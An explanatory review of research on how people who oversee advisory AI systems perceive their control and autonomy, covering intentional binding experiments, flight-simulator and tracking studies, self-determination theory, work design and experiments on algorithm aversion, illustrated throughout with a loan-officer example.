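# Perceived control and autonomy among people who oversee AI recommendations

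## What it means to feel in control beside an AI system

Perceived control is how far a person believes they determine the outcome of what they are doing. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and it now matters in practice for AI because banks, hospitals, courts and employers use advisory AI systems, which recommend decisions or actions. An overseer is the person with the authority to accept, change or stop what an AI system proposes or does. Overseers can feel more or less in control than they are.

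Interest in operators' sense of control comes partly from aviation and other heavily automated work. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes how automation moved operators from direct manual control to supervision, and how operators who have lost touch with the process have trouble detecting failures, understanding the system's current state and choosing what to do next. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Pagliari and colleagues suspect that a weakened experience of control contributes to this problem, but acknowledge that nobody yet understands the mechanism well. Some of the interest is also legal, since the European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk uses.

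### One loan officer, three arrangements

A loan officer at a bank might work in one of three ways. She might read each application and decide by herself. She and an AI system might both read the application, with the system recommending approval or refusal and nothing happening until she signs. Or the system might approve and refuse applications on its own while she watches the decisions on a screen and can press a button to stop a case before the bank pays out. Suppose she rates how much she determines who gets a loan, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The ratings below are invented for illustration.

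| Arrangement | What happens if she does nothing | Felt control, 1 to 7 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| She decides alone | No decision | 6 |
| She decides with an AI recommendation | No decision | 4 |
| She watches the system decide | The system's decision takes effect | 2 |

A person who decides with the help of an AI recommendation is a human in the loop, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person has contributed to it or approved it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person monitors it and can intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) mentions overwriting a decision, changing the inputs and passing the intervention on to somebody else as ways to do this.

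A finding about felt control means very little until one knows its baseline, the arrangement against which the rating is compared. Suppose a bank that had automated its lending returns the decision to a loan officer and keeps the system as her adviser. Her rating of felt control rises from 2 to 4, so human involvement has raised it. At a second bank, where officers had always decided alone, the same software is introduced and the rating falls from 6 to 4, so AI advice has lowered it. Officers at both banks now do the same job with the same software and give the same rating, so the findings differ only because the baselines do.

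Published studies use both baselines, and others. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment by Passalacqua and colleagues in which people training for an assembly task felt less autonomous when the system selected every decision than when they took part in the selection. That corresponds to the gap between 2 and 4. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) compares replying to emails by answering an AI system's questions with two baselines, writing unaided and writing prompts for the system. Participants rated both their sense of agency and their sense of control lower when they answered questions than in either baseline. The differences are large, but the reported statistics imply a sample of only twelve.

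In another comparison, which Faas and colleagues also discuss, De Vreede and colleagues found that participants who always had AI support available felt less autonomous than those who chose for each decision whether to see it. This finding is useful to designers, but it has no bearing on either change in the loan example because both groups had access to an AI system.

Even the "fully automated" condition that serves as a baseline in an experiment has a spectator, because somebody has to fill in the questionnaire. It may matter whether that spectator could have stopped the system. The officer's history may matter too. Someone who joined the bank last month and has never decided alone has no earlier 6 to compare with, and might rate the same desk a 5.

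### What "control" can refer to

Perceived control is the umbrella term for every kind of felt control. Perceived autonomy is narrower and refers to how free a person feels to make their own decisions in the task. An officer may feel free to decide each case as she sees fit and still believe that she has little influence over the outcomes, because head office reverses half of her decisions.

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and its effects. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, follow earlier psychologists in separating a feeling of agency from a judgement of agency. The feeling accompanies the action, and people tend to notice it only when something doesn't go as they expected. The judgement comes afterwards, when a person considers who or what caused the result. The judgement seems more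 natural to study for a loan approval. A strict definition by Cornelio and colleagues requires an individual's intentional action with a motor target, which excludes recommender systems and many autonomous systems. Didion and colleagues find that definition helpful in many situations but too narrow when the computer is plainly a second actor.

Pagliari and colleagues divide the sense of agency further, into senses of intentionality, initiation and control. They focus on control because people usually credit the system with initiating actions it decides on. The officer who watches the system likewise doesn't initiate its actions, so the open question is whether she feels in control of what follows.

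Actual control is the ability to notice that a recommendation or action is wrong and to change the outcome. An officer who sees only a score is unlikely to notice an error, and one who receives the full file after the money has gone can notice the error but no longer change the outcome. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) gives a related warning: when an AI assistant acts for a user, the user's final choice over whether to use what it produced does not by itself give them control over the action.

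People can feel in control when they are not. Didion and colleagues cite gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds stay the same. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on human-computer interaction, covers two papers on devices that electrically stimulate users' muscles to make them respond to an event sooner than they would unaided. When the experimenters delayed the stimulation slightly, but still triggered the movement before the users would have responded themselves, the users had a stronger experience of having acted. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that such illusions could help keep operators engaged, but also see an obvious ethical problem.

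Bennett and colleagues reviewed 161 papers on agency and autonomy from 1990 to 2022. Only 58 explicitly defined either term, and authors often used the two interchangeably. Eighty papers dealt only with what people could materially do or influence, 46 only with what they experienced, and 33 with both. The review also distinguishes carrying out a task from making decisions about it, and several of the papers suggest that people have less agency when they only make the decisions. An advisory AI system can put an officer in this position by taking over the reading and arithmetic and leaving the officer the decision.

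In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), "perceived autonomy" means the autonomy that people ascribe to the AI system. A reader who took it to mean the overseer's own autonomy would misread the result.

Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is how far a person acts on its output. An officer with forty files to clear by Friday may distrust the system and follow it anyway. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites earlier findings that reliance can rise under complexity and uncertainty while trust stays the same, and that explanations can improve people's understanding without changing their reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. A high rate of agreement does not prove it, since the system may have been right and the officer may have checked. *When History Overrides Intent* also separates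 reliance from authority. A person can rely heavily on an assistant's drafts without having given it permission to send them.

### Questionnaires, time judgements and behaviour

The simplest way to measure a feeling of control is with a questionnaire. Faas and colleagues had participants oversee a simulated delivery drone and measured their perceived autonomy with two statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently." The other was that the available actions restricted them so much that "I can hardly make my own decisions." The researchers scored this statement in reverse, so a 6 counted as a 2.

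Such items are easy to administer and understand, and they fit a task of any length. But the answers depend on exactly what the researchers ask. The drone statements suit an interface that blocks certain actions. A loan recommendation doesn't block any, so the officer could report complete freedom on both statements and still feel that she would have to explain to her manager why she rejected the system's advice.

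Ratings may also reflect what people have been told about their own part in events. In a study by Obhi and Hall that Didion and colleagues describe, people acting alongside a computer reported agency when the experimenters told them that they had caused the outcome. An indirect measure, which had shown agency when two humans acted together, did not show it with the computer. Ratings from different studies are also hard to compare, because the questionnaires differ and the same score doesn't mean the same thing on each. Researchers sometimes write their own surveys, as *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) points out. Others adapt an existing instrument. The household-robot study *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), for example, uses six items modelled on the Sense of Agency Scale by Tapal and colleagues.

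Psychologists can measure the sense of agency indirectly, without asking people about control, by having them judge time intervals. People tend to judge the interval between an action and its effect as shorter when the action is their own, a tendency called intentional binding. Suppose a tone follows a key press after 400 milliseconds. A participant might estimate the gap at 300 milliseconds when she pressed the key herself and at 380 when a machine pressed it (these figures are again invented). People misjudge short intervals anyway, so the evidence for a sense of agency is the 80-millisecond difference between the two conditions.

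Researchers collect these judgements in two ways. With the Libet clock, participants watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was at the time of the action or the effect, which shows whether the action, the effect or both seemed to shift in time. This method is robust but slow, and it interferes with other visual tasks. In interval estimation, participants estimate the time between the action and the effect. This is quicker and suits complex tasks, as Didion and colleagues explain, but it cannot distinguish a shift in the action from a shift in the effect.

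The larger difficulty is the time scale. The loan officer's signature takes effect in days, and the borrower may default two years later. Interval judgements cannot cover periods that long. Bennett and colleagues found only 13 papers on interactions of a few seconds or less, compared with 113 on episodes of up to a few hours and 77 on days or longer, and they think it is unclear how agency on one scale relates to agency on another. *Preserving Sense of Agency* mentions recent doubts about whether the indirect measures predict anything that matters to users.

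Ratings and time judgements can also disagree within a single experiment. Didion and colleagues had people give an instruction to a computer, whose action then produced an outcome. Time judgements showed a sense of agency over the computer's first action but none over the final outcome. Yet people judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and the instruction was specific. The two measures probably pick up different things, so a study that reports only one covers only part of the sense of agency.

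Then there is behaviour. Where the decision is a plain yes or no, researchers count how often people agree with the system, or how often they switch to its answer. Where it is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that their final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

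Suppose the officer first estimates an applicant's risk of default at 10 per cent, the system estimates 20 per cent, and she settles on 14 per cent. Her weight of advice is (14 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it fully. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that people often revise their first judgements only partially, which gives a weight between 0 and 1.

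The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and can give extreme values when the two are close. For example, an officer who goes from 19 to 21 after advice of 20 scores 2. Averages can hide differences in how people use advice. If one officer moves 40 per cent of the way towards the advice in every case, and another adopts it in four cases out of ten and ignores it in the other six, both average 0.4, though only the second may be sorting good advice from bad. The procedure also requires people to commit to an estimate before they see the advice, which many real systems do not.

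The weight of advice measures reliance. It varies with prior knowledge, uncertainty, the stakes and the adviser's apparent expertise. An officer may give the system a weight of 0.9 because she feels overruled by it or because she has freely concluded that its recommendation is better than her own judgment.

### Why autonomy should matter

That last difference is central to self-determination theory, the account of motivation that researchers on autonomy and technology cite most. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, hold that people have three innate psychological needs. Competence is the need to be effective and to attain outcomes one values. Relatedness is the need to feel connected to others. Autonomy is the need to act with volition, in agreement with one's own sense of self. They argue that nobody stays psychologically healthy for long if any of these needs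 is neglected, even if they don't consciously value it.

The evidence that autonomy matters comes largely from experiments on intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do something because it is interesting. Deci and Ryan cite a meta-analysis of 128 studies in which tangible rewards that depended on doing the task reduced intrinsic motivation. Threats, surveillance, evaluation and deadlines also reduced it, while offering a choice increased it. Deci and Ryan argue that these conditions change what people see as the cause of their behaviour. A person who works under threat or for a reward comes to see the cause as external and loses interest.

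For the bank officer, this suggests that having the last word may not be enough. If her quarterly review lists every case in which she departed from the recommendation, she knows her decisions are being evaluated, and according to the theory her motivation should suffer even though she is free to reject any recommendation. Competence also matters. Deci and Ryan interpret the evidence as showing that positive feedback raises intrinsic motivation only when people feel responsible for the good performance, so praise for approvals that the system proposed might do little for hers. These are extrapolations, since most of the experiments used activities that people already found interesting, and checking loan files may not be one. The theory does allow for dull work that a person has come to regard as important.

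Deci and Ryan object that others wrongly equate autonomy with independence or with an internal locus of control, the belief that outcomes depend on oneself. An officer who thinks the scoring system is fairer than her own hunches can always follow it and still act with full autonomy in their sense, even though her perceived control is low. The questionnaires do not always separate these concepts. The drone study's statement about deciding "independently" is closer to independence than to volition, so such an officer might score low on it.

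Self-determination theory explains that people have these needs. For how a job might meet them, researchers on AI oversight have turned to work design, the study of how tasks and responsibilities affect the people who carry them out, and in particular to the SMART model that Parker and Knight (2024) set out in *The SMART model of work design*. It groups the characteristics of work under five headings:

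- stimulating: variety of tasks and skills, and problems to solve
- mastery: clear roles and feedback on how one is doing
- autonomous: control over decisions, timing and methods
- relational: support from others, and work that matters to somebody
- tolerable: demands that do not overload people or conflict with one another

Transformative Work Design's *SMART Work Design*, a page that presents the model to practitioners, uses "Agency" for the A in SMART, where the paper uses "Autonomous". "Agency" here refers to the job and is unrelated to the sense of agency that psychologists measure in milliseconds.

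In the model, choice and control over decisions and methods lead people to feel autonomous, which makes their work more meaningful to them, and over time that meaning increases motivation and job satisfaction. Parker and Knight found the model's five-part structure in a survey of 1,107 working people and again in one of 709. They then followed 573 people over three waves, and each part, measured at the first wave, predicted job satisfaction at the third, either directly or through an intermediate step such as meaningfulness. The time order is some evidence that the effects run in the direction the model proposes, but these were surveys of ordinary jobs, and nobody was randomly assigned more or less autonomy.

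One case is close to that of the officer who watches. *Design Work to Prevent Burnout*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers by the model's developers, describes a mining company that introduced fully automated trains, ran them from thousands of kilometres away, and kept more than 500 drivers in case the automation failed. It seldom did, and the drivers spent much of their time on jobs like polishing the trains. Over half were dissatisfied, and more than a third were bored at least half the time. They scored below the researchers' benchmarks on stimulating work, mastery and autonomy, and some said they were forgetting how to drive. Because those benchmarks came from other research, they don't show how far the drivers' ratings fell when the automated trains arrived. The drivers had lost most of their work as well as their independence, so it is hard to attribute their dissatisfaction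 to the loss of autonomy alone.

If perceived autonomy drives meaning and motivation, an employer might try to create the perception without giving people actual autonomy. Faas and colleagues warn that a system could offer its overseer "pseudo-choices", or small adjustments with hardly any practical effect, and she might still feel autonomous. Responses to their two questionnaire statements would not show whether an overseer had real choices or pseudo-choices.

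## Laboratory measures of the sense of agency under automation

Psychologists who study automation often measure intentional binding in addition to asking people to rate their control. Intentional binding is the apparent shortening of the time between one's own action and its effect. The experiments below use time judgements, short ratings or both, in tasks where an action takes effect within seconds.

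### How a binding experiment works

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review by Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), describes the original procedure, which has four blocks of trials. In every block, the participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds. Two blocks provide baselines. In one, she presses a key whenever she likes, with no tone following, and reports where the hand was when she pressed. In the other, she hears a tone at a random moment, without pressing anything, and reports where the hand was when it sounded. In the remaining two blocks, her key press produces a tone 250 milliseconds later, and she reports the time of the press in one block and the time of the tone in the other.

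Suppose, with invented figures, that she reports a lone key press 5 milliseconds too early on average and a lone tone 10 milliseconds too late. When the press causes the tone, she reports the press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 40 milliseconds too early. Her reported time for the press has shifted 20 milliseconds towards the tone (action binding), and her reported time for the tone has shifted 50 milliseconds towards the press (effect binding). She now reports the two events as 195 milliseconds apart. With her baseline errors, they would have been 265 milliseconds apart, so the total binding is 70 milliseconds.

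Interval estimation needs a comparison too. In the usual version, participants also estimate the gap between two events that they only observe, as Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) explain in *Intentional Binding*. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026), a commentary on how researchers use the method, points out that simply underestimating the true interval is a judgement error, not binding. Individual judgements are also very noisy, so researchers have to average many trials and cannot measure a person's sense of agency at a given moment.

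It is unclear why the interval should shrink. Gutzeit and colleagues describe a standard model in which an internal pacemaker emits pulses and the brain counts them to judge how much time has passed. The pacemaker might slow down between a cause and its effect, or attention might shift from the passing of time to the action, so that the person misses some pulses. The attention account also predicts shorter estimates whenever a task is more demanding. This complicates research on automation, which usually makes tasks less demanding.

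### A flight simulator with four levels of automation

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used the measure in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, watched an aircraft follow a planned route on a screen. When another aircraft appeared on the route, the system marked it with a red circle. Avoiding it required choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it, and the level of automation determined how much of this the participant did. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds a message reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They completed nine trials at each of four levels of automation, in random order. After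 each set of nine they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

| Level of automation | Chooses heading | Sets heading | Engages it | Estimated delay | Rated causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant | Shortest | Highest |
| Automatic decision | System | Participant | Participant | Longer | Lower |
| Automatic decision and setting | System | System | Participant | Longer still | Lower still |
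| Full automatic control | System | System | System | Longest | Lowest |

Both measures changed significantly at every level. The effects were very large, with a partial eta squared (an effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.69 for the time estimates and 0.79 for the ratings, but these figures are imprecise because there were only thirteen participants. The level of automation significantly affected time estimates only at the two longer delays, not at 750 milliseconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window that depends on the task, but this explanation is post hoc, and earlier studies had found weaker binding at longer delays.

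They also correlated the two measures across the four levels for each participant. The average correlation was −0.84, so longer estimates went with lower ratings, and they take this as support for intentional binding as a measure of agency. But any two quantities that both change steadily with automation will correlate strongly over four points, whether or not they are otherwise related. A correlation within participants also does not show that people who feel more in control show more binding than other people do.

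The time estimates have other possible explanations. Under full automatic control, participants had no key press to time, so they judged the interval between a green light and a sound. That alone could have lengthened their estimates, since researchers normally use an observed pair of events like this as the baseline for binding. It cannot explain the differences between the other three levels, where participants always pressed the same button, but workload might. Someone who has just worked out a heading and dialled it in has been busier than someone who only pressed a button, and on the attention account the busier person should judge the delay as shorter.

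The ratings are more straightforward, although Wen and colleagues note that people who notice several conditions tend to rate each differently even if they feel the same in all of them. The ratings also fit an experiment described by Pagliari and colleagues, in which participants' sense of agency was strongest when they could choose among the most alternatives and weakest when they had only one. In the simulator, a participant who received a heading from the system had one action left to perform.

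At the three levels with a button press, the participant was a human in the loop, because the command took effect only after they engaged it. Under full automatic control, the participant could only watch, and so had less control than a human on the loop, who can intervene. At the automatic-decision level, the system displayed a heading that the participant had to set, which made it closer to an instruction than to a recommendation. Berberian and colleagues therefore show what happens when people lose parts of a task, but they did not test what happens when people consider a proposal and may reject it.

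### When assistance raises felt control

Other experiments found that help from a computer can increase the sense of agency. In one by Wen, Yamashita and Asama, participants used two keys to move a dot to a goal while the computer prevented the dot from moving away from it. They performed better and felt more in control than participants without this help. Inoue, Takeda and Kimura found the same even when they told participants about the assistance.

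*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) tested several levels of computer assistance. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably and changed width. The computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage. If a participant's own steering would have put the cursor 100 pixels off, it appeared 67 pixels off with 33 per cent automation and 10 with 90 per cent. With full automation, it stayed on the centre however the participant moved the joystick. Nobody told the participants about the automation. After each trial, which lasted about 17 seconds, they rated from 1 to 7 how far the cursor had been under their control and how well they had performed.

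Each of the two experiments had thirty participants. In one, compared with manual control, participants rated their control higher with 33 per cent automation (a medium-sized effect, Cohen's d = 0.65) and lower with full automation. Ratings with 66 per cent automation did not differ significantly from those with manual control. In the other experiment, ratings of control at 80, 85 and 90 per cent automation also did not differ significantly from those with manual control, but ratings at 95 per cent and full automation were lower. Participants rated performance higher than with manual control at every level of automation.

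Ueda and colleagues conclude that automation boosts the sense of agency until it exceeds 90 per cent, but their data support a narrower claim. Only 33 per cent automation produced a rating reliably above manual control. Ratings from 66 to 90 per cent showed no clear difference from manual control, and ratings declined at 95 per cent. Remarkably, though, participants did not feel less in control when the computer was removing nine tenths of their error.

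Ueda and colleagues explain this by proposing that people combine two sources of information: how well the task is going, and whether what they see matches what they expected from their own movements. With modest help, the mismatch is small and hard to notice, so good performance counts for more. With nearly complete automation, the mismatch becomes obvious. Participants also stopped seeing most of their own errors, and their unseen steering drifted further from the target as automation increased, which widened the mismatch. The researchers expect the turning point to differ between tasks. It might come later on a tanker, for example, because the ship responds slowly and the effects of steering are hard to predict.

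Giersiepen, Heinrich and colleagues found evidence in *Am I in control?* (2025) that apparent success contributes to the sense of agency. Forty-eight participants steered a spaceship along a winding path, received positive, neutral or negative feedback after each trial, and then rated their control over the steering. The researchers had balanced the feedback in advance so that it did not depend on performance. Positive feedback still raised the ratings of control, and negative feedback lowered them by more. Some of the increase that Ueda and colleagues found may therefore come from people believing that they are doing well.

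These results do not simply contradict Berberian's, because "automation" meant different things in the two laboratories. In the flight simulator, the system took over whole steps from the participant. In the tracking task, participants moved the joystick the entire time, even under full automation, and the computer blended its corrections into the result. They could therefore keep comparing their movements with the cursor's, while simulator participants issued one command and waited. Tracking participants could also see performance improve with automation, whereas simulator participants learned only whether the conflict had been resolved. The questions differed too, with simulator participants asked about having caused a manoeuvre and tracking participants about having the cursor under control.

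A loan officer whose software quietly corrected her slips while she filled in a form would be in a situation similar to the tracking task. If the software filled in the form and left her to sign it, her situation would be closer to the flight simulator. She would plausibly feel more in control with the first program and less with the second. Complete automation, however, lowered the ratings in both experiments.

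### An assistance system that shows its confidence

One proposal for restoring the sense of agency is to make systems less opaque. Le Goff and colleagues found that people felt more agency, performed better and accepted a system more readily when it showed what it was about to do. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, later tested a simple form of explicability, in which the system displayed its confidence in each option as a number from 0 to 100. Such a score gives much less information than the explanations that designers add to advisory AI systems.

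Participants watched a cloud of dots for 800 milliseconds, judged whether the coherent dots were moving left or right, and pressed an arrow key to avoid them. On some trials they chose the key themselves, and on others they had to press the one the system had chosen. The system showed its confidence on half of the trials. One version of the system was less accurate than the participants on average, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. A tone followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay by choosing 250, 750 or 1,250 milliseconds. Each participant completed 432 trials. The researchers excluded six of the 40 participants because their estimates barely tracked the true delays, which left 34 for analysis.

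Participants underestimated the delay by an average of 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system, 146 with the middle one and 127 with the most reliable. The researchers interpreted a larger underestimate as stronger binding, which would mean the sense of agency was highest with the least reliable system. The 32-millisecond difference between the least and most reliable systems was significant, but modest for a scale with steps of 500 milliseconds. It would arise if participants chose the next shorter answer in about one trial in sixteen with the least reliable system.

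Reliability affected binding only when the system displayed its confidence, with an underestimate of 184 milliseconds for the least reliable system and 121 for the most reliable. Taking away the participant's choice did not weaken binding. When the system did not display its confidence, binding was stronger on trials where the system chose the key (156 milliseconds) than on trials where the participant did (121). When it did display its confidence, the two kinds of trial did not differ significantly. The paper's abstract links higher agency to the more explicable system, but the results include no overall effect of displayed confidence on binding, only its interactions with reliability and with who chose the key.

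At the end of each block, participants also rated the system's acceptability, meaning how useful and satisfying it was. Average usefulness rose with reliability, from 45 to 55 to 67, and satisfaction rose from 39 with the least reliable system to 74 with the most reliable. Displaying confidence added four or five points to each rating. Participants therefore liked the most reliable system best, although they showed the least binding with it. A designer who aimed to maximize binding would choose the system that was wrong most often.

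Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted stronger binding with an unreliable system, because people need to put in more effort when they cannot depend on its help. They suggest that binding reflects this effort and that acceptability is closer to the experience of control. This is plausible, but it makes binding a doubtful measure of felt control. The experiment cannot settle the question because the researchers did not ask participants to rate their control directly. They feared that participants who had just reported feeling in control would rate the system as more acceptable.

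### Giving instructions to a computer

In all of these experiments the machine helps with a person's task. Didion and colleagues instead studied people giving instructions that a computer carries out, an arrangement that is becoming more common with AI. They built on a two-person experiment by Pfister and colleagues, in which a leader's key press prompted a follower to press a second key. The leader's time judgements showed binding for the follower's key press, but neither person's judgements showed binding for the effect of that key press.

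Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a synthetic voice and ran two online studies. In the first, which included 35 participants in the analysis, a key press caused a beep, the computer then spoke a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants underestimated the time between their key press and the beep, and overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. The researchers worried that the beep was an unnatural intermediate step and that participants had no reason to care where the square went.

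The second study, with 47 participants in the analysis, removed the beep and turned the square into a game character that could win or lose ten points. Participants either chose left or right with an arrow key and heard the computer repeat their choice, or pressed the space bar and left the choice to chance. The time judgements indicated binding between the key press and the voice but none between the voice and the character's movement. Whether the participant had chosen the direction made no difference.

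Participants also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the character to move. Unlike the other measure, these ratings differed greatly: participants mostly rated themselves in control when they had chosen the direction and mostly not when chance had. With the space bar, they gave low ratings whether they won or lost points, so a good outcome was not enough for a high rating.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people have no immediate feeling of agency over the outcomes of their instructions, and that designers who want people to take responsibility should make them stop and reflect. The ratings support the claim about judgement well. The evidence that people lack a feeling of agency is weaker, because the interval for the final outcome began with the computer's voice. Neither the start nor the end of that interval was the participant's own action, so it resembles the observed pair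 of events that other researchers use as a baseline. Participants did not judge the whole interval from their key press to the character's movement, so it is unknown whether those two events would have seemed closer together.

### Agency or perceived causation?

The disagreement between ratings and time judgements is part of a wider dispute about what binding measures. The argument that binding reflects intention rests largely on experiments with involuntary movements. When researchers used magnetic stimulation of the brain to make a participant's finger move, the movement and the following tone seemed further apart. Critics reply that participants couldn't predict when the stimulation would come, and Gutzeit and colleagues cite an experiment in which the difference between voluntary and involuntary movements disappeared once researchers controlled for predictability. *A Bayesian psychophysics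 model of sense of agency* (2019) also uses a judgement about causes to reproduce both the compression and the separation, without requiring an intention.

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, posed the most direct challenge. In virtual reality, participants pressed a button themselves, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it go down on its own. They judged the interval before a tone to be equally short whether they or the virtual hand pressed the button, and longer when the button moved alone. In a follow-up, participants reported more agency when they had acted themselves, a difference that the time judgements did not show. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post from the research team, offers the alternative explanation that the brain draws together in time any events it takes to have a common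 cause, including a person's own actions and their effects.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this result. They suspected that presenting intervals in random order had pulled participants' estimates towards an average, which would hide real differences, so they presented each length in its own block. Their 26 participants estimated the interval at 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button, 308 when it moved alone and 335 when a virtual hand pressed it. If a visible cause were enough for binding, the virtual hand should have produced a shorter estimate than the button alone. A second experiment returned to random order and still found more compression for participants' own actions, and an attempted exact replication also failed to reproduce the original findings. These results strengthen their case against Suzuki and colleagues but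 weaken their explanation of the original result, since random order should have reproduced it.

Even a reliable difference between acting and watching may reflect movement rather than agency, because only the person who acts moves. To separate the two, Gutzeit and colleagues first confirmed that their task produced ordinary binding when they compared acting with watching, then had participants press a key and see a colour change in both conditions. In one, the key press caused the change. In the other, colours had been changing throughout the trial, so the last change seemed likely to have happened anyway. Participants felt responsible only when their key press caused the change, yet their time judgements did not differ between conditions. Desantis and colleagues (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, had found earlier that binding was no stronger when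 participants could predict exactly which tone their action would produce, but thought it too early to say whether this weakened the link with agency.

The conclusions of Wiesing and Zimmermann and of Gutzeit and colleagues may both be right if binding depends on performing an action and not on feeling responsible for what follows. Defenders of a link between binding and agency can still answer that one's own action is a special case of a cause, so the two will often occur together. That is a reason to expect them to agree in many experiments, as they did in the flight simulator, but binding alone is not enough to infer felt control. Berberian's conclusion about automation still holds because the ratings of control also support it. Vantrepotte's results, which include no such ratings, are better read as evidence about effort or attention.

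### From key presses to recommendations

Within each study, the same people worked under every arrangement, so differences between people cannot explain the results. The experiments show that people can feel less like the cause of an outcome even when it cannot happen without them. In the flight simulator, no command took effect until the participant pressed the button, but participants' ratings fell as the system took over choosing and setting the heading. A loan officer who signs decisions prepared by software might feel the same way, even though no loan goes out without her signature. The experiments also show that people can feel more in control because a computer has made them look competent, which gives designers a reason to be wary of high ratings.

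None of these experiments involved people weighing the reasons for and against a recommendation. The simulator participants had no grounds for rejecting a heading. Ueda and colleagues concealed the assistance, so participants could not evaluate it, and in Didion and colleagues' studies the computer followed instructions instead of giving advice. The closest case is the dot task when participants chose for themselves and could see the system's confidence, which they were free to use or ignore. But they saw the dots for less than a second, learned at once whether they were right, and received the same 40 euros whatever they chose.

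A loan officer has minutes or days to think. She may know something about the applicant that the system lacks, change her mind after seeing its advice, and have to defend her decision to a manager. The laboratory tasks included none of these conditions, any of which could strengthen or weaken her perceived control. The experiments also did not record what participants would have decided before they saw the system's choice, so they cannot distinguish participants who gave in to the system from those who already agreed with it. Didion and colleagues likewise do not claim that the results of their simple game apply to personal agents, remote surgery or autonomous command systems.

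## Experiments that let people change what the AI recommends

In most of the laboratory tasks described so far, participants could not reject what the computer proposed. Researchers in forecasting and management have run experiments in which they could. The argument behind this work is that people who can change a recommendation feel that they determine the outcome, so they trust the system more and are therefore willing to use it. This appeals to people who have to introduce advisory AI systems. For example, a loan officer who resents software that decides for her might welcome the same software if she could correct it.

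These experiments give people some say over an algorithm's output. They usually compare this with a system whose output people can't change, rather than with a person working alone, so they are relevant to the rise from 2 to 4 in the loan example. The researchers rely heavily on behaviour. They observe whether people choose an algorithm and how closely they follow it, and often infer from this what people feel.

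### A little control over a forecast

Statistical models often forecast better than people do, but people tend to abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have also seen it outperform a human forecaster. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which reports the best-known experiments on this problem, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) suspected that people would tolerate an imperfect model if they could step in when they thought it was wrong.

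In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real American high-school students had ranked in a standardised mathematics test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and gave a percentile from 1 to 100. A statistical model predicted the rankings from the same facts, and the researchers told participants that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a 5-dollar bonus if their official forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the truth on average, and a dollar less for every further 5 percentiles of error.

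Before they started, most participants had to commit to using either the model or their own judgement for all 20 students. The groups differed in what those who chose the model could do with its forecasts. In a second study, with 816 people online, the researchers reduced the permitted adjustment to see when people would lose interest in using the model.

| Study | What participants could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
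|---|---|---|
| First | Change nothing | 32% |
| First | Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| First | Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second | Change nothing | 47% |
| Second | Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Move each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The last three shares do not differ significantly. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over a forecast but not necessarily more of it. They did not test limits below 2 or above 10 percentiles, so we don't know whether a limit of 1 would have deterred people or a limit of 20 would have attracted more.

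The smallest limit provides the best evidence that participants cared about control. Moving a forecast by up to 2 percentiles could reduce the average error of 17.5 by at most 2, and the bonus changed only in steps of 5 percentiles, so hardly anyone could expect to earn more this way. Participants with this limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average. Those with a limit of 10 moved them by 5.0, and one would expect a person who disagrees with a forecast by 5 to use the full 2 when that is the limit.

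The large gap between no adjustment and a small one may have other causes. Participants who chose the unchangeable model still had to enter a forecast for every student, even though none of these forecasts counted. If they expected this, they may have disliked the idea of doing pointless work. The researchers also described the unchangeable option as using "only" the model's estimates, but left out "only" when participants could adjust them.

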